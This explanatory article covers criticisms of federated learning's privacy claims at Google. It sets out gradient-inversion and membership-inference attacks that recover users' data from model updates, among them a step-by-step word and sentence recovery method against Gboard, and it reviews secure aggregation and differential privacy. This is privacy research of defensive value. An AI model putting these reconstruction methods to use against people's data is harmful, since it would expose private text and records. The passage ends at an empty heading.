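# Criticisms of federated learning's privacy claims and the answers of Daniel Ramage's collaborators at Google

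## What the Google team claimed and what its critics deny

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device uses its own data to compute changes to the model, called an update, and sends only that update to a central server, which averages the updates. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016 and soon tried it in Gboard, the company's phone keyboard. They presented it as a way to reduce privacy risk, because what a person types stays on the phone. Other researchers then showed that an update can reveal the data used to compute it, and argued that leaving data on the device does not by itself keep it private.

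Daniel Ramage, one of the inventors of federated learning, has worked on it and on privacy technologies at Google since 2011, according to his staff page, Google Research's *Daniel Ramage*. He is now a research director there, the title he uses in Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. Brendan McMahan, Kallista Bonawitz, Peter Kairouz, Hubert Eichner and Zheng Xu wrote most of the papers and posts that make the team's case, in varying combinations and usually with Ramage.

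### One round of federated averaging

The original algorithm comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A round begins when the server picks a random fraction of the available devices and sends each one the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters), written w. Each device splits its local data into small batches. For every batch b it measures the model's error ℓ, computes the gradient of that error (how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly), and takes a small step in the direction that lowers it:

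w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b)

Here η sets the size of the step. The device goes through all its batches, perhaps several times over, and sends back the parameters it ends up with. The server knows which model it sent out, so it can subtract one from the other. That difference is the update, whichever of the two forms the device transmits. The server then takes a weighted average of the results:

new w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

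where wₖ is the result from device k, nₖ is the number of training examples on that device, and n is the total across the devices in the round. A phone with 300 examples counts three times as much as a phone with 100. The next round starts from the new w.

The repeated local steps exist to reduce communication, since phones upload slowly. On a next-word prediction task that McMahan and colleagues built from 10 million public social-network posts, federated averaging reached 10.5% accuracy in 35 rounds. A simpler version, with one gradient step per device per round, needed 820 rounds. The extra steps were not chosen for privacy, and with or without them, every participating device sends the server something it has computed directly from its owner's data.

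Real deployments are larger than the formula suggests. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey that Kairouz and McMahan edited and Ramage co-wrote, gives typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds, spread over one to ten days. Phones typically take part only while idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.

### Who might learn something

Whether this arrangement protects anyone depends on who the observer is. Avent and colleagues classify possible observers by where they can access the system, and *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes who has access at most of those points at Google.

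| Party | What it can see | In Gboard |
|---|---|---|
| A participating device | The model the server sends, in the rounds the device joins | Hundreds to thousands of phones per round |
| The server | Every message from every device, including updates | A service run by a team separate from the keyboard team |
| Engineers and analysts | Averaged models, possibly from many training runs | Engineers on an access list for that particular use |
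| Anyone holding the final model | Its predictions or, on a fully compromised phone, its parameters | Potentially anyone with the keyboard |

The server is the most important party in this dispute. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but analyzes everything it receives. A malicious server deviates from the protocol to learn about a user, for example by sending one phone a doctored model. Zhang and colleagues report that Google's service averages individual updates immediately, without logging them or giving anyone access to them. Access lists, code review and a requirement that more than one person authorize sensitive actions enforce this. These controls are serious, but Google applies them to itself, and a phone's owner cannot see whether they are working.

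The Gboard team applies its strongest formal protection to the final model because far more people can get hold of it than can reach the server.

### The team's case

McMahan and colleagues argued in 2016 that federated learning carries less privacy risk than the usual approach of copying everyone's data into a data center and training there. Even a stored dataset stripped of names remains a risk, they argued, because an attacker can join it with other data and identify people again. A federated update contains only the minimum needed to improve one particular model, and the server can discard it after applying it. Averaging the updates doesn't require knowing who sent them, so devices could in principle send them through an anonymizing network such as Tor. McMahan and colleagues called this a direct application of the principle of data minimization from a 2012 White House report on consumer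 privacy. For suitable applications, they wrote, an attacker could target only the device, rather than both the device and the cloud.

They also invoked the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory under which no computation on a dataset can add information about what the dataset describes. An update therefore never contains more information about a user than the raw data does. This guarantee is correct but weak, since it would hold even for an update that revealed every word the user typed. They added that updates will generally contain much less information than the raw data, but this claim about typical cases does not follow from the theorem.

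The first footnote in McMahan and colleagues' paper describes a case where an update reveals which words a user typed. Suppose the model has one parameter for each word in its vocabulary and represents a message by which words occur in it. In a simple linear model, the gradient for each word is the model's error multiplied by the number of times the word appears, so it is exactly zero for any word the user did not type. Whoever receives the gradient can list the words on the phone by finding the nonzero entries. McMahan and colleagues thought that the sum of many gradients from a denser model would be harder to attack, "though attacks are still possible". In the main text they granted that the method still requires "some trust of the server", and they left differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the results) and secure multi-party computation to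 future work.

The public announcement the following April made a stronger claim than the paper and did not include a warning like the footnote's. In *Federated Learning*, McMahan and Ramage (2017) wrote that the technique brings smarter models, lower latency and less power consumption, "all while ensuring privacy". They wrote that the training data remains on the phone and that the cloud stores no individual updates. They had also developed secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of many updates but no single one. It was not yet in production, and they expected to deploy it "in the near future". During those first keyboard tests, encryption protected an update on its way to Google, but once it arrived, its secrecy depended on Google following its own rules.

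Later technical writing pulled the claim back. By 2019 Avent and colleagues, Ramage among them, stated that the basic method offers "still no formal guarantee of privacy", since someone who knows the previous model and one user's gradient might be able to infer a training example. In 2021 Bonawitz, Kairouz, McMahan and Ramage set out the privacy principles on which the team has relied since, and which Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, restate and extend. Two of them carry most of the weight:

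- **Data minimization** limits what each party can see while the processing goes on. The system collects only what the task needs, aggregates it early, discards it soon and restricts access at every stage.
- **Data anonymization** concerns the result. Whatever the system releases should reveal nothing unique to one person.

A system can do well at data minimization and poorly at anonymization, or the reverse. A keyboard model that has learned to complete a stranger's credit card number fails at anonymization even if nobody at the company ever saw what the stranger typed. A company could also achieve anonymization with very little minimization by gathering everyone's messages in a data center and releasing a model trained on them with so much noise that nobody could learn anything about an individual from it.

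The team claims that federated learning minimizes data by design, but not that it ensures anonymization. In *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, McMahan and Thakurta (2022) write that such systems "structurally incorporate" data minimization, but that on anonymization "FL on its own does not directly tackle this problem". Their post announced a Spanish-language keyboard model with a formal differential privacy guarantee, which the team had to add using methods beyond federated learning.

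### The critics' case

The most direct attack on the privacy claim is *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021), by Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues at the Vector Institute, the University of Toronto and the Alan Turing Institute. They call the protection "but a thin facade" and write that federated learning in its naive form gives "little to no guarantees" against leakage to the server or to other users.

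Boenisch and colleagues start by assuming that the company running the server, or a rogue employee inside it, is untrustworthy. They defend this assumption, which a supporter of federated learning might call extreme, by arguing that leaving data on the device was supposed to stop exactly this attacker. Their argument is reasonable, because a user who trusted the company completely would have much less reason to care whether it received the messages themselves or a summary of them.

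In basic federated learning, a phone computes its update from private data and sends it without a step to remove private information. Earlier researchers had used such updates to work out whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference) and to reconstruct the data itself (gradient inversion). In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) studied Gboard's next-word model and reported recovering typed words with high accuracy.

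In a second paper, *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, the Toronto group (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes confidentiality, which means that data does not leave the user's device, from privacy, which means that the outputs of the computation do not leak sensitive facts about the user's input. The group argues that federated learning aims at confidentiality but does not provide privacy, and that "nothing in the design of FL prevents information leakage". On this view, the root cause of the reconstruction attacks is the method's lack of privacy protection, so the attacks are expected and do not depend on a bug.

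The 2023 paper adds that the server writes the model, chooses which devices take part in each round and can enroll new devices, while users get few assurances about any of it. Boenisch and colleagues cite research finding that two or three employees are generally enough to approve a change to a firm's code, so a few people acting together could make an otherwise honest server malicious for a handful of rounds. The internal controls that Zhang and colleagues describe are more reliable against a lone insider than against a small group. The critics conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise on their own device to protect themselves. That noise damages the model, and some users may not have the control they would need for either option.

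All of this concerns what a server could do, whether or not Google has done it. It also does not refute the 2016 comparison. An update held briefly in memory can be a smaller risk than a permanent archive of everyone's typing, even if a determined server operator could extract text from the update. The team compared federated learning with central collection, while the critics measure it against the idea that the company cannot learn what is on the phone.

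### How close the two positions are

The critics and the Google team use different terms for nearly the same two ideas. What the critics call confidentiality is the core of what the Google team calls data minimization, and what the critics call privacy closely resembles the team's data anonymization. Both sides agree that federated learning by itself provides the first but not the second.

The Google team and Boenisch and colleagues disagree about whether a user's update counts as an output. The Google team treats it as an intermediate step and applies anonymization to the final model, which reaches engineers or the public. In the team's view, a system that lets the server read an update has not minimized data enough. Boenisch and colleagues treat the update as an output because it leaves the user's hands and the adversary receives it. If the update leaks information, they consider privacy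 to have failed, however well the final model is anonymized. A strong anonymization guarantee for the final model therefore does not address their main complaint.

By 2024 the team had conceded a good deal of this in print. Daly and colleagues, who include Ramage, McMahan, Kairouz, Eichner and Xu, divide the field's practice into three generations and grade each against their privacy principles. Three of the four principles, in condensed form, look like this:

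| Principle | 2017–2020 | 2021–2024 | From 2025 (a goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data minimization | Data stays on devices; the server aggregates focused updates at once | Aggregation methods can also hide single updates from the provider | Devices can verify that only specific workloads have access |
| Data anonymization | "No formal anonymization" | Differential privacy, with some trust in the server | Strong protection even against a malicious provider |
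| Verifiability | Outsiders can inspect any open-source code; confirming what code a device runs is difficult | No change | Devices and servers check each other's code |

The first column covers the years of the "ensuring privacy" announcement. Daly and colleagues write that systems of that generation "still suffered from the possibility of exposing private information through model updates", which a malicious provider could exploit. They cite the 2021 paper by Boenisch and colleagues, among other works, on this danger. They add that saying a system is "doing FL" is not, "and has never been", enough to describe its privacy properties. That is a fair reading of the 2016 paper, given its footnote and its remark about trust, but it fits the 2017 announcement badly. A member of the public would have concluded from the announcement that the method itself protected privacy.

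With that much agreed, three questions still divide the two sides:

- How much of a person's data can a server recover from one update under the conditions of a real deployment?
- Do secure aggregation and differential privacy protect that person when the server itself may be malicious?
- Can users, or auditors acting for them, check what the server actually does?

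## What a server can learn from one phone's update

An honest-but-curious server has the model it sent to a phone, the update the phone returned, and the training procedure that produced the update. How much of the owner's data it can recover from these depends heavily on whether the data is text or images.

### Searching for data that fits the update

Zhu, Liu and Han published the general method of gradient inversion in 2019, under the title "Deep Leakage from Gradients". It treats the unknown data as the answer to a search problem, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, write in essentially this form:

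x′, y′ = arg min ‖∇ℓ(w; x′, y′) − g‖²

Here g is the gradient computed on the phone, w is the model, ℓ is its error, and x′ and y′ are an invented input and label. The server starts with random noise as x′ and computes the gradient it would produce. It measures how far that gradient is from g, changes x′ slightly to shrink the distance, and repeats these steps thousands of times. If the search succeeds, x′ becomes the phone's training image.

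If the phone took a single training step, the server can calculate the gradient g exactly by dividing the change in the parameters by the step size. If the phone took several steps, the server has only a combination of gradients from slightly different versions of the model.

The 2019 demonstration used small, shallow image networks. Later researchers replaced the squared distance between the two gradients with the angle between them and added a preference for smooth images, which extended the attack to larger photographs. The attack works badly on text because words, unlike pixels, cannot be adjusted in small steps. When Suliman and Leith ran the 2019 method on the message "how are you doing", one result after 1,500 iterations was "how are sure cow".

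### Reading words off the Gboard model

Suliman and Leith found a method that recovers words from updates to Gboard's next-word model without any search. The model gives each of the 9,502 words in its dictionary a probability of coming next. Each word has an output bias, a parameter that raises or lowers the word's score regardless of context. Training raises the bias of words that came next and lowers the bias of the others.

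Let p(t, k) be the probability that the model gave word k at position t in the phone's text, and let cₖ be the number of times the owner typed that word. The gradient of the error with respect to the word's bias is then

gₖ = Σₜ p(t, k) − cₖ

Let p be the probability the model gives a word at a given position. Each position where the owner typed the word adds p − 1, which is negative, to the word's gradient, and every other position adds a small positive p. A word the owner never typed therefore has a positive gradient, and a typed word usually has a negative one. Checking the sign can miss very common words, because the model expects them at many positions and the small probabilities add up, but common words reveal the least.

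The sign of each word's gradient alone reveals which words were typed. Unused words have nonzero gradients in this model, whereas their gradients are exactly zero in the simpler model described in McMahan and colleagues' 2016 footnote.

Suliman and Leith give the example of one training step, of size 0.001, on the sentence "learning online is not so private". Only six of the 9,502 entries were negative, and they belonged to the six typed words. The entry for "private" was −0.000995. Dividing by the step size gives a gradient of about −0.995, which means the model had given the word a total probability of about 0.005. The paper's table labels these figures as changes in the parameters, but their signs are those of the gradient. A training step subtracts the gradient, so the parameters of typed words rise.

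Recovering the order of the words takes more work, and the attacker uses the phone's updated model as a text generator:

1. Start a sentence with one of the recovered words.
2. Ask the updated model for the next word, allowing only words from the recovered list, and take the most likely one. Repeat until the sentence is complete.
3. Do the same from every other recovered word, which produces far too many sentences.
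4. Score each sentence by how much less surprising the updated model finds it than the original model did, and keep the highest scores.

To test both attacks, Suliman and Leith extracted the model from the Gboard app and trained it on a public collection of American text messages. They did not intercept any real user's update. Each simulated phone held 16 to 256 four-word sentences, about the average length in Gboard's training data, and trained for 1 to 1,000 epochs (passes through the data).

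Word recovery remained accurate regardless of the amount of text, number of epochs or batch size. Extra local steps do little to hide the words, because each step tends to push a typed word's bias in the same direction. Sentence recovery was less robust, so the evidence that whole messages can be recovered is weaker. It improved as training went from 50 to 100 to 1,000 epochs, since a model that has seen the same messages a thousand times has nearly memorized them. Real devices seldom train for so long. Fan and colleagues reviewed published systems and industrial software and found that a single step or a single epoch is most common. After one step, Suliman and Leith could sometimes still rebuild sentences well by multiplying the change in the parameters before generating text.

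Suliman and Leith also tried adding random noise on the phone. Mild noise at every training step made the attack pick up false words. In one test, only about 300 of the roughly 600 words it extracted were real. The real words had the largest entries, so a simple cutoff removed most of the false ones, and this still worked with noise a hundred times stronger. Adding noise once, to the finished parameters, protected better. Word recovery fell sharply at a standard deviation of 0.01. At 0.1 the sentences were unrecoverable, but the model was also useless. Suliman and Leith did not calibrate these amounts to a formal privacy guarantee, so their tests show only that uncalibrated noise fails.

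The attack cannot recover words outside the dictionary, such as unusual names and slang, because the phone replaces all of them with one placeholder before training. This removes some of the most identifying material, but the remaining words can still be sensitive, since even an unordered list is enough for keyword surveillance. Suliman and Leith add that most data Google collects from Android phones carries an identifier that the company can link to the owner's account. The attack requires the server's operator to examine one phone's update by itself, which Google says its service does not allow.

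### Testing whether one record was used

Membership inference requires less than reconstruction because the attacker already has a candidate record and only has to test whether it was used. If a model was trained on patients with one disease, learning that someone's record was used can reveal their diagnosis. In the Gboard model, the sign of a word's gradient provides this test for single words. With other kinds of data, an attacker can compute the gradient the candidate would produce and check how closely it aligns with the update.

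Ji, Maag and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, compared a test that uses gradients with one that uses only the model's error on the candidate record. They scored each test by the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random outside record, so guessing scores 0.5. Against ordinary federated learning, the gradient test scored 0.74 and the error test 0.52, so nearly all of the attacker's advantage in this experiment came from seeing the gradients. A score of 0.74 is still well short of certainty, and because it is an average, it does not measure how often an attacker could be confident about a particular person.

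### Whether image reconstruction works under realistic conditions

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that some of the image attacks relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a shared model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded in 2023 that an attacker might recover sensitive information from the models the providers exchanged, and the project did not continue. Valadi and colleagues consider such fears exaggerated for images, judging reconstruction "improbable in modern, performance-optimized configurations". Five of the seven work at Scaleout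 Systems, a federated learning company, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Two papers at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025 disagreed about how serious the attacks are. In *SoK*, first released as a preprint, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) agreed with Valadi and colleagues and called the attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Fan and colleagues built a stronger attack and concluded that realistic systems remain vulnerable. In April 2026, *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported recovering thousands of records exactly, but its attack involved a different kind of server.

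| Study | Data and models | Examples per batch | Local steps | Server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Photographs; ResNet-18 and other classifiers | 1 to 100 | 1 to 10 | Honest-but-curious | Works on fewer than about 30 images, each under 64 × 64 pixels |
| Fan and colleagues | Photographs and medical images; mostly ResNet10, a small classifier | 16 to 64 | 1 to 12 | Honest-but-curious | Most images recoverable after one step, about a fifth after twelve |
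| Valadi and colleagues | Photographs; modern classifiers and object detectors | Mostly 1 | 1 | Honest-but-curious | One standard modern classifier leaks a partial image, and resists once the batch holds two |
| Diana and colleagues | Income survey records; small fully connected network | 2,048 | 1 | Malicious | Every record recovered in 11 rounds |

Both USENIX papers found that extra local steps make the attack less effective. Du and colleagues measured how different the attacker's copies looked from the originals, counting anything above 0.1 as unrecognizable. With four small photographs, the standard attack scored 0.02 after one step and 0.25 after eight. Fan and colleagues used a measure on which higher scores are better for the attacker and anything below 10 is meaningless. On microscope images of lung and colon tissue, their attack's score fell from 18.4 after one step to 13.6 after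 twelve.

Researchers disagree about what counts as safe. After twelve steps, three volunteers judged that 20.4% of Fan and colleagues' copies strongly matched the content of the original images, against 0.35% for an earlier attack. Leaking a fifth of its images would be a serious breach for a hospital, but a volunteer's opinion that two tissue samples look alike is weak evidence that the copy reveals anything about the patient. Du and colleagues make the same point with photographs of clocks, in which the attacks recovered the outline but not the time.

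Researchers also disagree about why the search fails. Fan and colleagues blame the search itself. A ResNet10 has about 4.9 million parameters and a small handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the gradient supplies far more equations than unknowns and probably fits only one image. Their attack matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values and takes more cautious steps. The counting argument doesn't cover a batch of 64 color images at 224 × 224 pixels, which contains about 9.6 million unknown values, more than the number of parameters. Du and colleagues prove that in such cases different batches can produce the same gradient.

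Valadi and colleagues argue that many modern networks give the search no useful direction toward the true image. They moved in a straight line from random noise to the true image and, at points along the way, compared the next step on that line with ten random steps of equal length. For one object detector in its normal training mode, the best random step reduced the mismatch more than the step toward the true image did 97% of the time. This is good evidence that a search starting from noise would fail on that network. The lack of a useful direction does not explain every failure, because on two other networks the gradient did point toward the true image and the attack still failed.

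Small design choices can decide whether an attack works. Valadi and colleagues recovered recognizable images from batches of 16 when a ResNet-18 normalized its data before each filtering step, but not when it did so afterward. Their results make the older attacks look impractical on large modern image models. However, they warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the vulnerable designs, so this reassurance does not extend to many of the hospitals that might want it. They also did not try Fan and colleagues' newer partial matching attack, which had some success on a vision transformer, a type of model that defeated the attack Valadi's group used. How well partial matching would work on large modern image models remains an open question.

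The attack by Diana and colleagues shows that large batches do not stop a malicious server, but it is not evidence about a curious one. If only one record activates a neuron in the first layer, dividing the gradient of the neuron's weights by the gradient of its bias gives that record exactly. In an ordinary batch, many records activate the same neuron and their values mix, so the server sends doctored parameters that separate them. The attack also certifies which of its results are correct, which matters for tables of numbers because a wrong row can look as plausible as a right one.

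### Why text is easier to recover exactly

Very little of this reassurance applies to keyboard models. An image classifier is trained to predict a short label such as "clock", whereas a next-word model is trained to predict the words its user typed. Text also comes from a finite vocabulary, which makes it harder to search by small adjustments but lets an attacker test every possible word in turn.

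*DAGER* (2024) uses this second property against transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of d numbers. In the first attention layer, the gradient of one weight matrix is made up of weighted sums of the lists for the batch's tokens. If the batch has fewer than d tokens, these sums span only a lower-dimensional slice of the d-dimensional space, so the list for a token the phone never used will almost certainly lie outside it. The server checks the whole vocabulary at every position and keeps the tokens whose lists lie inside. It then uses the second layer's gradient in the same way to find which tokens follow one another.

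The attack requires only an honest-but-curious server with no prior knowledge of the data. On GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and BERT, it recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly. Larger models can be more exposed because a larger embedding dimension lets the attack recover more tokens.

The check stops working once the number of tokens approaches d. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) call this limit a wall in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, and have since passed it even with summed updates. Below this limit, the effect of batch size depends on the model. *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that DAGER weakens on BERT as batches grow but remains strong on GPT-2, and concludes that larger batches alone do not guarantee privacy.

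Du and colleagues doubt that such attacks threaten large language models in practice, because training batches for those models can contain millions of tokens and devices with limited bandwidth often send only part of the gradient. These doubts are reasonable for large models, but they hardly apply to Gboard, whose model is small enough to train on a phone and whose users each contribute a modest amount of text.

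### Whether removing the server helps

One way to keep a server from seeing a phone's update is to remove the server. In decentralized learning, each device sends its update directly to a few neighboring devices and averages the updates it receives from them. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) argue in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* that this makes privacy worse, because each participant sees its neighbors' updates separately, as a server would, and can run the same attacks. An ordinary participant in federated learning sees only the average of everyone's updates.

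The averages also hide less about individual devices. In one example from Pasquini and colleagues, five devices form a chain, and by the time the fifth device's update reaches the first, repeated averaging has reduced its weight to 1/54. The first device's model therefore mostly reflects the few devices closest to it. They conclude that decentralized learning can at best match federated learning on privacy, and only if every device connects to every other, which removes the practical advantages of decentralizing.

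Ji and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that the earlier comparison assumed a trustworthy federated server. A curious server sees every update, while a curious neighbor sees only some. Under simplified statistical assumptions, they prove that an observer learns less on average in a decentralized network unless all devices are connected. Their membership tests gave mixed support, as decentralizing lowered the gradient test's score from 0.74 to 0.54 but raised the error test's score from 0.52 to 0.57.

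The two results are compatible because they concern different observers. Ji and colleagues' average falls because most participants never see a given device's update, but the neighbors that receive it see all of it. In their main experiment the observer had four neighbors among nine other devices, so a phone's owner in such a network would expose her update to four strangers instead of one company.

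## Whether secure aggregation and differential privacy protect users

Most of the attacks described so far need one phone's update by itself. Google uses secure aggregation to hide individual updates from the server, and differential privacy to limit what the sum of the updates or the finished model reveals about any one person. How much these methods protect users depends on what the server's operator is willing to do.

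### How phones hide their updates in a sum

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed the secure aggregation protocol with Ramage. They presented it in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) and published a fuller version in 2017. Suppose phones A, B and C hold the values 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 4 for A and B, 10 for A and C, and 3 for B and C. One phone in each pair adds the mask to its value, and the other subtracts it.

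| Phone | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +4, +10 | 19 |
| B | 7 | −4, +3 | 6 |
| C | 9 | −10, −3 | −4 |

The server adds 19, 6 and −4 and gets 21, the correct sum, because the masks cancel. A real update has one value for each parameter, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. A masked value is then equally likely to be any number in the range, so it reveals nothing about the original value.

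The phones have no direct connection to one another, so the server relays their messages. Each phone creates a private key and a matching public key, and sends out only the public one. When two phones each combine their own private key with the other's public key, they get the same secret, which the server cannot work out from the public keys. Both phones then use that secret to generate the same long list of masks.

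Phones often lose their connection partway through. If C drops out before sending its number, the server has 19 + 6 = 25 instead of 12, because the masks A and B shared with C don't cancel. Each phone therefore splits its private key into pieces beforehand and gives one to each of the others. If C drops out, the remaining phones send the server enough pieces to rebuild C's key, recompute its masks and subtract the extra 13.

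That repair would expose C if its message were only late, because the server could then remove the masks. Each phone therefore adds a second mask and splits it among the others too. The others help the server remove the second mask of a phone that finished, or rebuild the key of a phone that did not, but never do both for the same phone.

In the original secure aggregation protocol, each phone's work grew in proportion to the number of phones in the round. Hartmann and Kairouz (2023) report in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* that in Google's newer version, this work grows only with the logarithm of that number, which makes larger rounds practical.

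### What differential privacy guarantees

A sum can still give someone away, for instance if only one person in the group types a certain phrase and the model learns it. Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020), in *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, state the limit that differential privacy sets as follows:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here A is the training procedure, including its random noise. D and D′ are two groups of users that differ by one person, and S is any set of possible results. Apart from a small allowance δ, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with that person's data as without it.

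D and D′ differ by everything one person contributed, so the guarantee is at the user level. A guarantee that covered only single messages would be much weaker, since one person may contribute thousands. The user-level guarantee weakens quickly for groups. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculate that a guarantee of (1, 10⁻⁸) for one user becomes (16, 0.53) for a group of sixteen, which is almost no protection for a phrase they all type.

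Training with differential privacy changes an ordinary round in two ways. First, each phone clips its update Δ, shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit C:

Δ′ = Δ · min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

With a clipping limit of 5, an update of length 20 shrinks to a quarter of its size, while one of length 3 stays the same. The server then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped updates, with a standard deviation of zC, where z is the noise multiplier and C is the clipping limit.

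Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, used a noise multiplier of 7 and at least 6,500 phones per round. For the British English model they chose a clipping limit of 5, so the noise had a standard deviation of 35. Dividing by 6,500 phones reduces that to about 0.005 per parameter, so large rounds let the team add a lot of noise without ruining the model.

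### Why Google adopted DP-FTRL

Earlier methods added fresh noise in every round and relied on choosing participants uniformly at random, which leaves an observer unsure whether a given person took part. Google's server cannot choose that way because it can pick only from available phones. For this reason, Ramaswamy and colleagues declined to claim an ε for the Spanish keyboard model they trained in 2020. They estimated that ε would have been 5.36 with four million phones and perfectly random selection.

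DP-FTRL, short for differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader, does not need random selection. It adds noise to the running total of all updates since training began, and groups the rounds into blocks that each get one draw of noise. The total after seven rounds consists of rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7, so it contains three draws instead of seven. The total after 2,000 rounds contains six draws.

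The differential privacy guarantee depends on how rarely each phone takes part. Google uses a timer on each phone to make it wait before joining again. For the Spanish model, Xu and colleagues lengthened the wait from one day to six. The minimum gap between a phone's contributions rose from 313 rounds to 526, and ε fell from 8.9 to 5.37.

A phone can wait between contributions only if enough other phones can fill the rounds. Among Gboard's models, the Portuguese model for Portugal has the weakest guarantee and the one for Brazil has the strongest. Portugal has an estimated 0.83 million eligible phones, and each could contribute up to eight times. Brazil has about 16.6 million. Training for the Brazilian model limited each phone to two contributions in 2,000 rounds and used more than 12,000 phones per round, along with an improved version of DP-FTRL (Xu and Zhang, 2024, *Advances in private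 training for production on-device language models*).

### Whom each method protects from whom

DP-FTRL is a form of central differential privacy, in which the server adds the noise. It protects people from anyone who obtains the model, but the server could still look at the updates or leave the noise out. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the service provider carrying out the method correctly.

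| Method | Who adds noise | Protects against | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation alone | Nobody | A curious server reading one update | Honest key exchange and enough honest phones |
| Central differential privacy | The server | People who obtain the model | An honest server |
| Distributed differential privacy | Every phone, in small shares | A curious server and people who obtain the model | Secure aggregation and enough honest phones |
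| Local differential privacy | Every phone, in full | Any server, even a malicious one | The phone's own software |

The last two rows differ greatly in how much noise each phone adds. Boenisch and colleagues give this noise as σc under local differential privacy and σc/√(M − 1) under distributed differential privacy, where c is the clipping limit, σ the noise multiplier and M the number of phones in the round. With 1,000 phones, each adds about 1/32 of the noise it would need on its own, so the model loses less accuracy.

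### What Google has deployed

In October 2022 Suliman and Leith, of Trinity College Dublin, wrote that to their knowledge nobody had deployed secure aggregation in the real world, and that Gboard did not use it. Google had announced in 2021 that it was using federated learning for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that guesses how much text a user wants to select. In March 2023 Hartmann and Kairouz reported that all updates and performance measurements from that training now went through secure aggregation. They presented this as progress since 2021 but did not say when the change happened, so Suliman and Leith's statement may have been out of date for Android when it appeared.

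The first deployments in Gboard were modest. Zhang and colleagues reported in June 2023 that Google had launched one model trained with secure aggregation. It has about 1,000 parameters and helps decide when to correct a key press. That month Google also launched a US English next-word model that combined secure aggregation with DP-FTRL.

The combined model also had a better formal guarantee. It scored 0.25 on ρ, an alternative scale on which smaller values again mean more protection, while its predecessor scored 1.31. Training took 1,360 rounds instead of 2,800, and no phone contributed more than twice, compared with seven times before. Secure aggregation did not cause the better guarantee, because ρ measures only the server's noise, but it did add protection from a curious server.

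By February 2024, Google had launched more than thirty Gboard language models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The last column of the table below shows the factor by which one person's data could change the probability of a result.

| Next-word model | ε | e^ε |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 13.69 | about 880,000 |
| Spanish, Spain (2022) | 8.9 | about 7,300 |
| English, US, with secure aggregation (2023) | 4.49 | about 89 |
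| Spanish, Spain (2024) | 3.42 | about 31 |
| Portuguese, Brazil (2024) | 0.994 | about 2.7 |

Xu and Zhang reported in *Synthetic and federated* (July 2025) that every Gboard production language model trained on user data now had a differential privacy guarantee. Google had replaced all the older models that lacked one and adopted a newer algorithm, BLT-DP-FTRL. Xu and Zhang gave no new values of ε and described the training system as having "a trusted server".

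Smart Text Selection uses distributed differential privacy, so its guarantee also covers what a curious server sees. But Hartmann and Kairouz put its ε "in the hundreds". At ε = 100, e^ε has 44 digits. Daly and colleagues later acknowledged that the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee. Still, the noise more than doubled the model's score on a standard test of how well a model avoids memorizing planted phrases.

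### What these values of ε mean for a user

Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a person's data was or was not used. Leaving δ aside, the Brazilian guarantee, with an ε of 0.994, puts a real limit on what anyone can learn from the model, because seeing it can raise the attacker's confidence to at most 73%. The Portuguese guarantee, with an ε of 13.69, sets almost no limit, since it allows that confidence to rise to 99.9999%.

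In their 2024 post, Xu and Zhang call a guarantee strong at ε = 1 and reasonable at ε = 10, so the model for Portugal does not qualify even as reasonable. They reply that tests of real models suggest the models are "potentially more private than the worst-case DP guarantees imply". This is plausible because the bound must hold against an attacker who knows everyone else's data and has seen every intermediate model, whereas most real attackers have only the final model.

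Still, a test can only show that a particular attack failed. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their own measurements cannot rule out a stronger attack, such as one that inspects the model's parameters directly. Such tests are the main evidence that the models with high ε protect privacy.

### Finding one person in many sums

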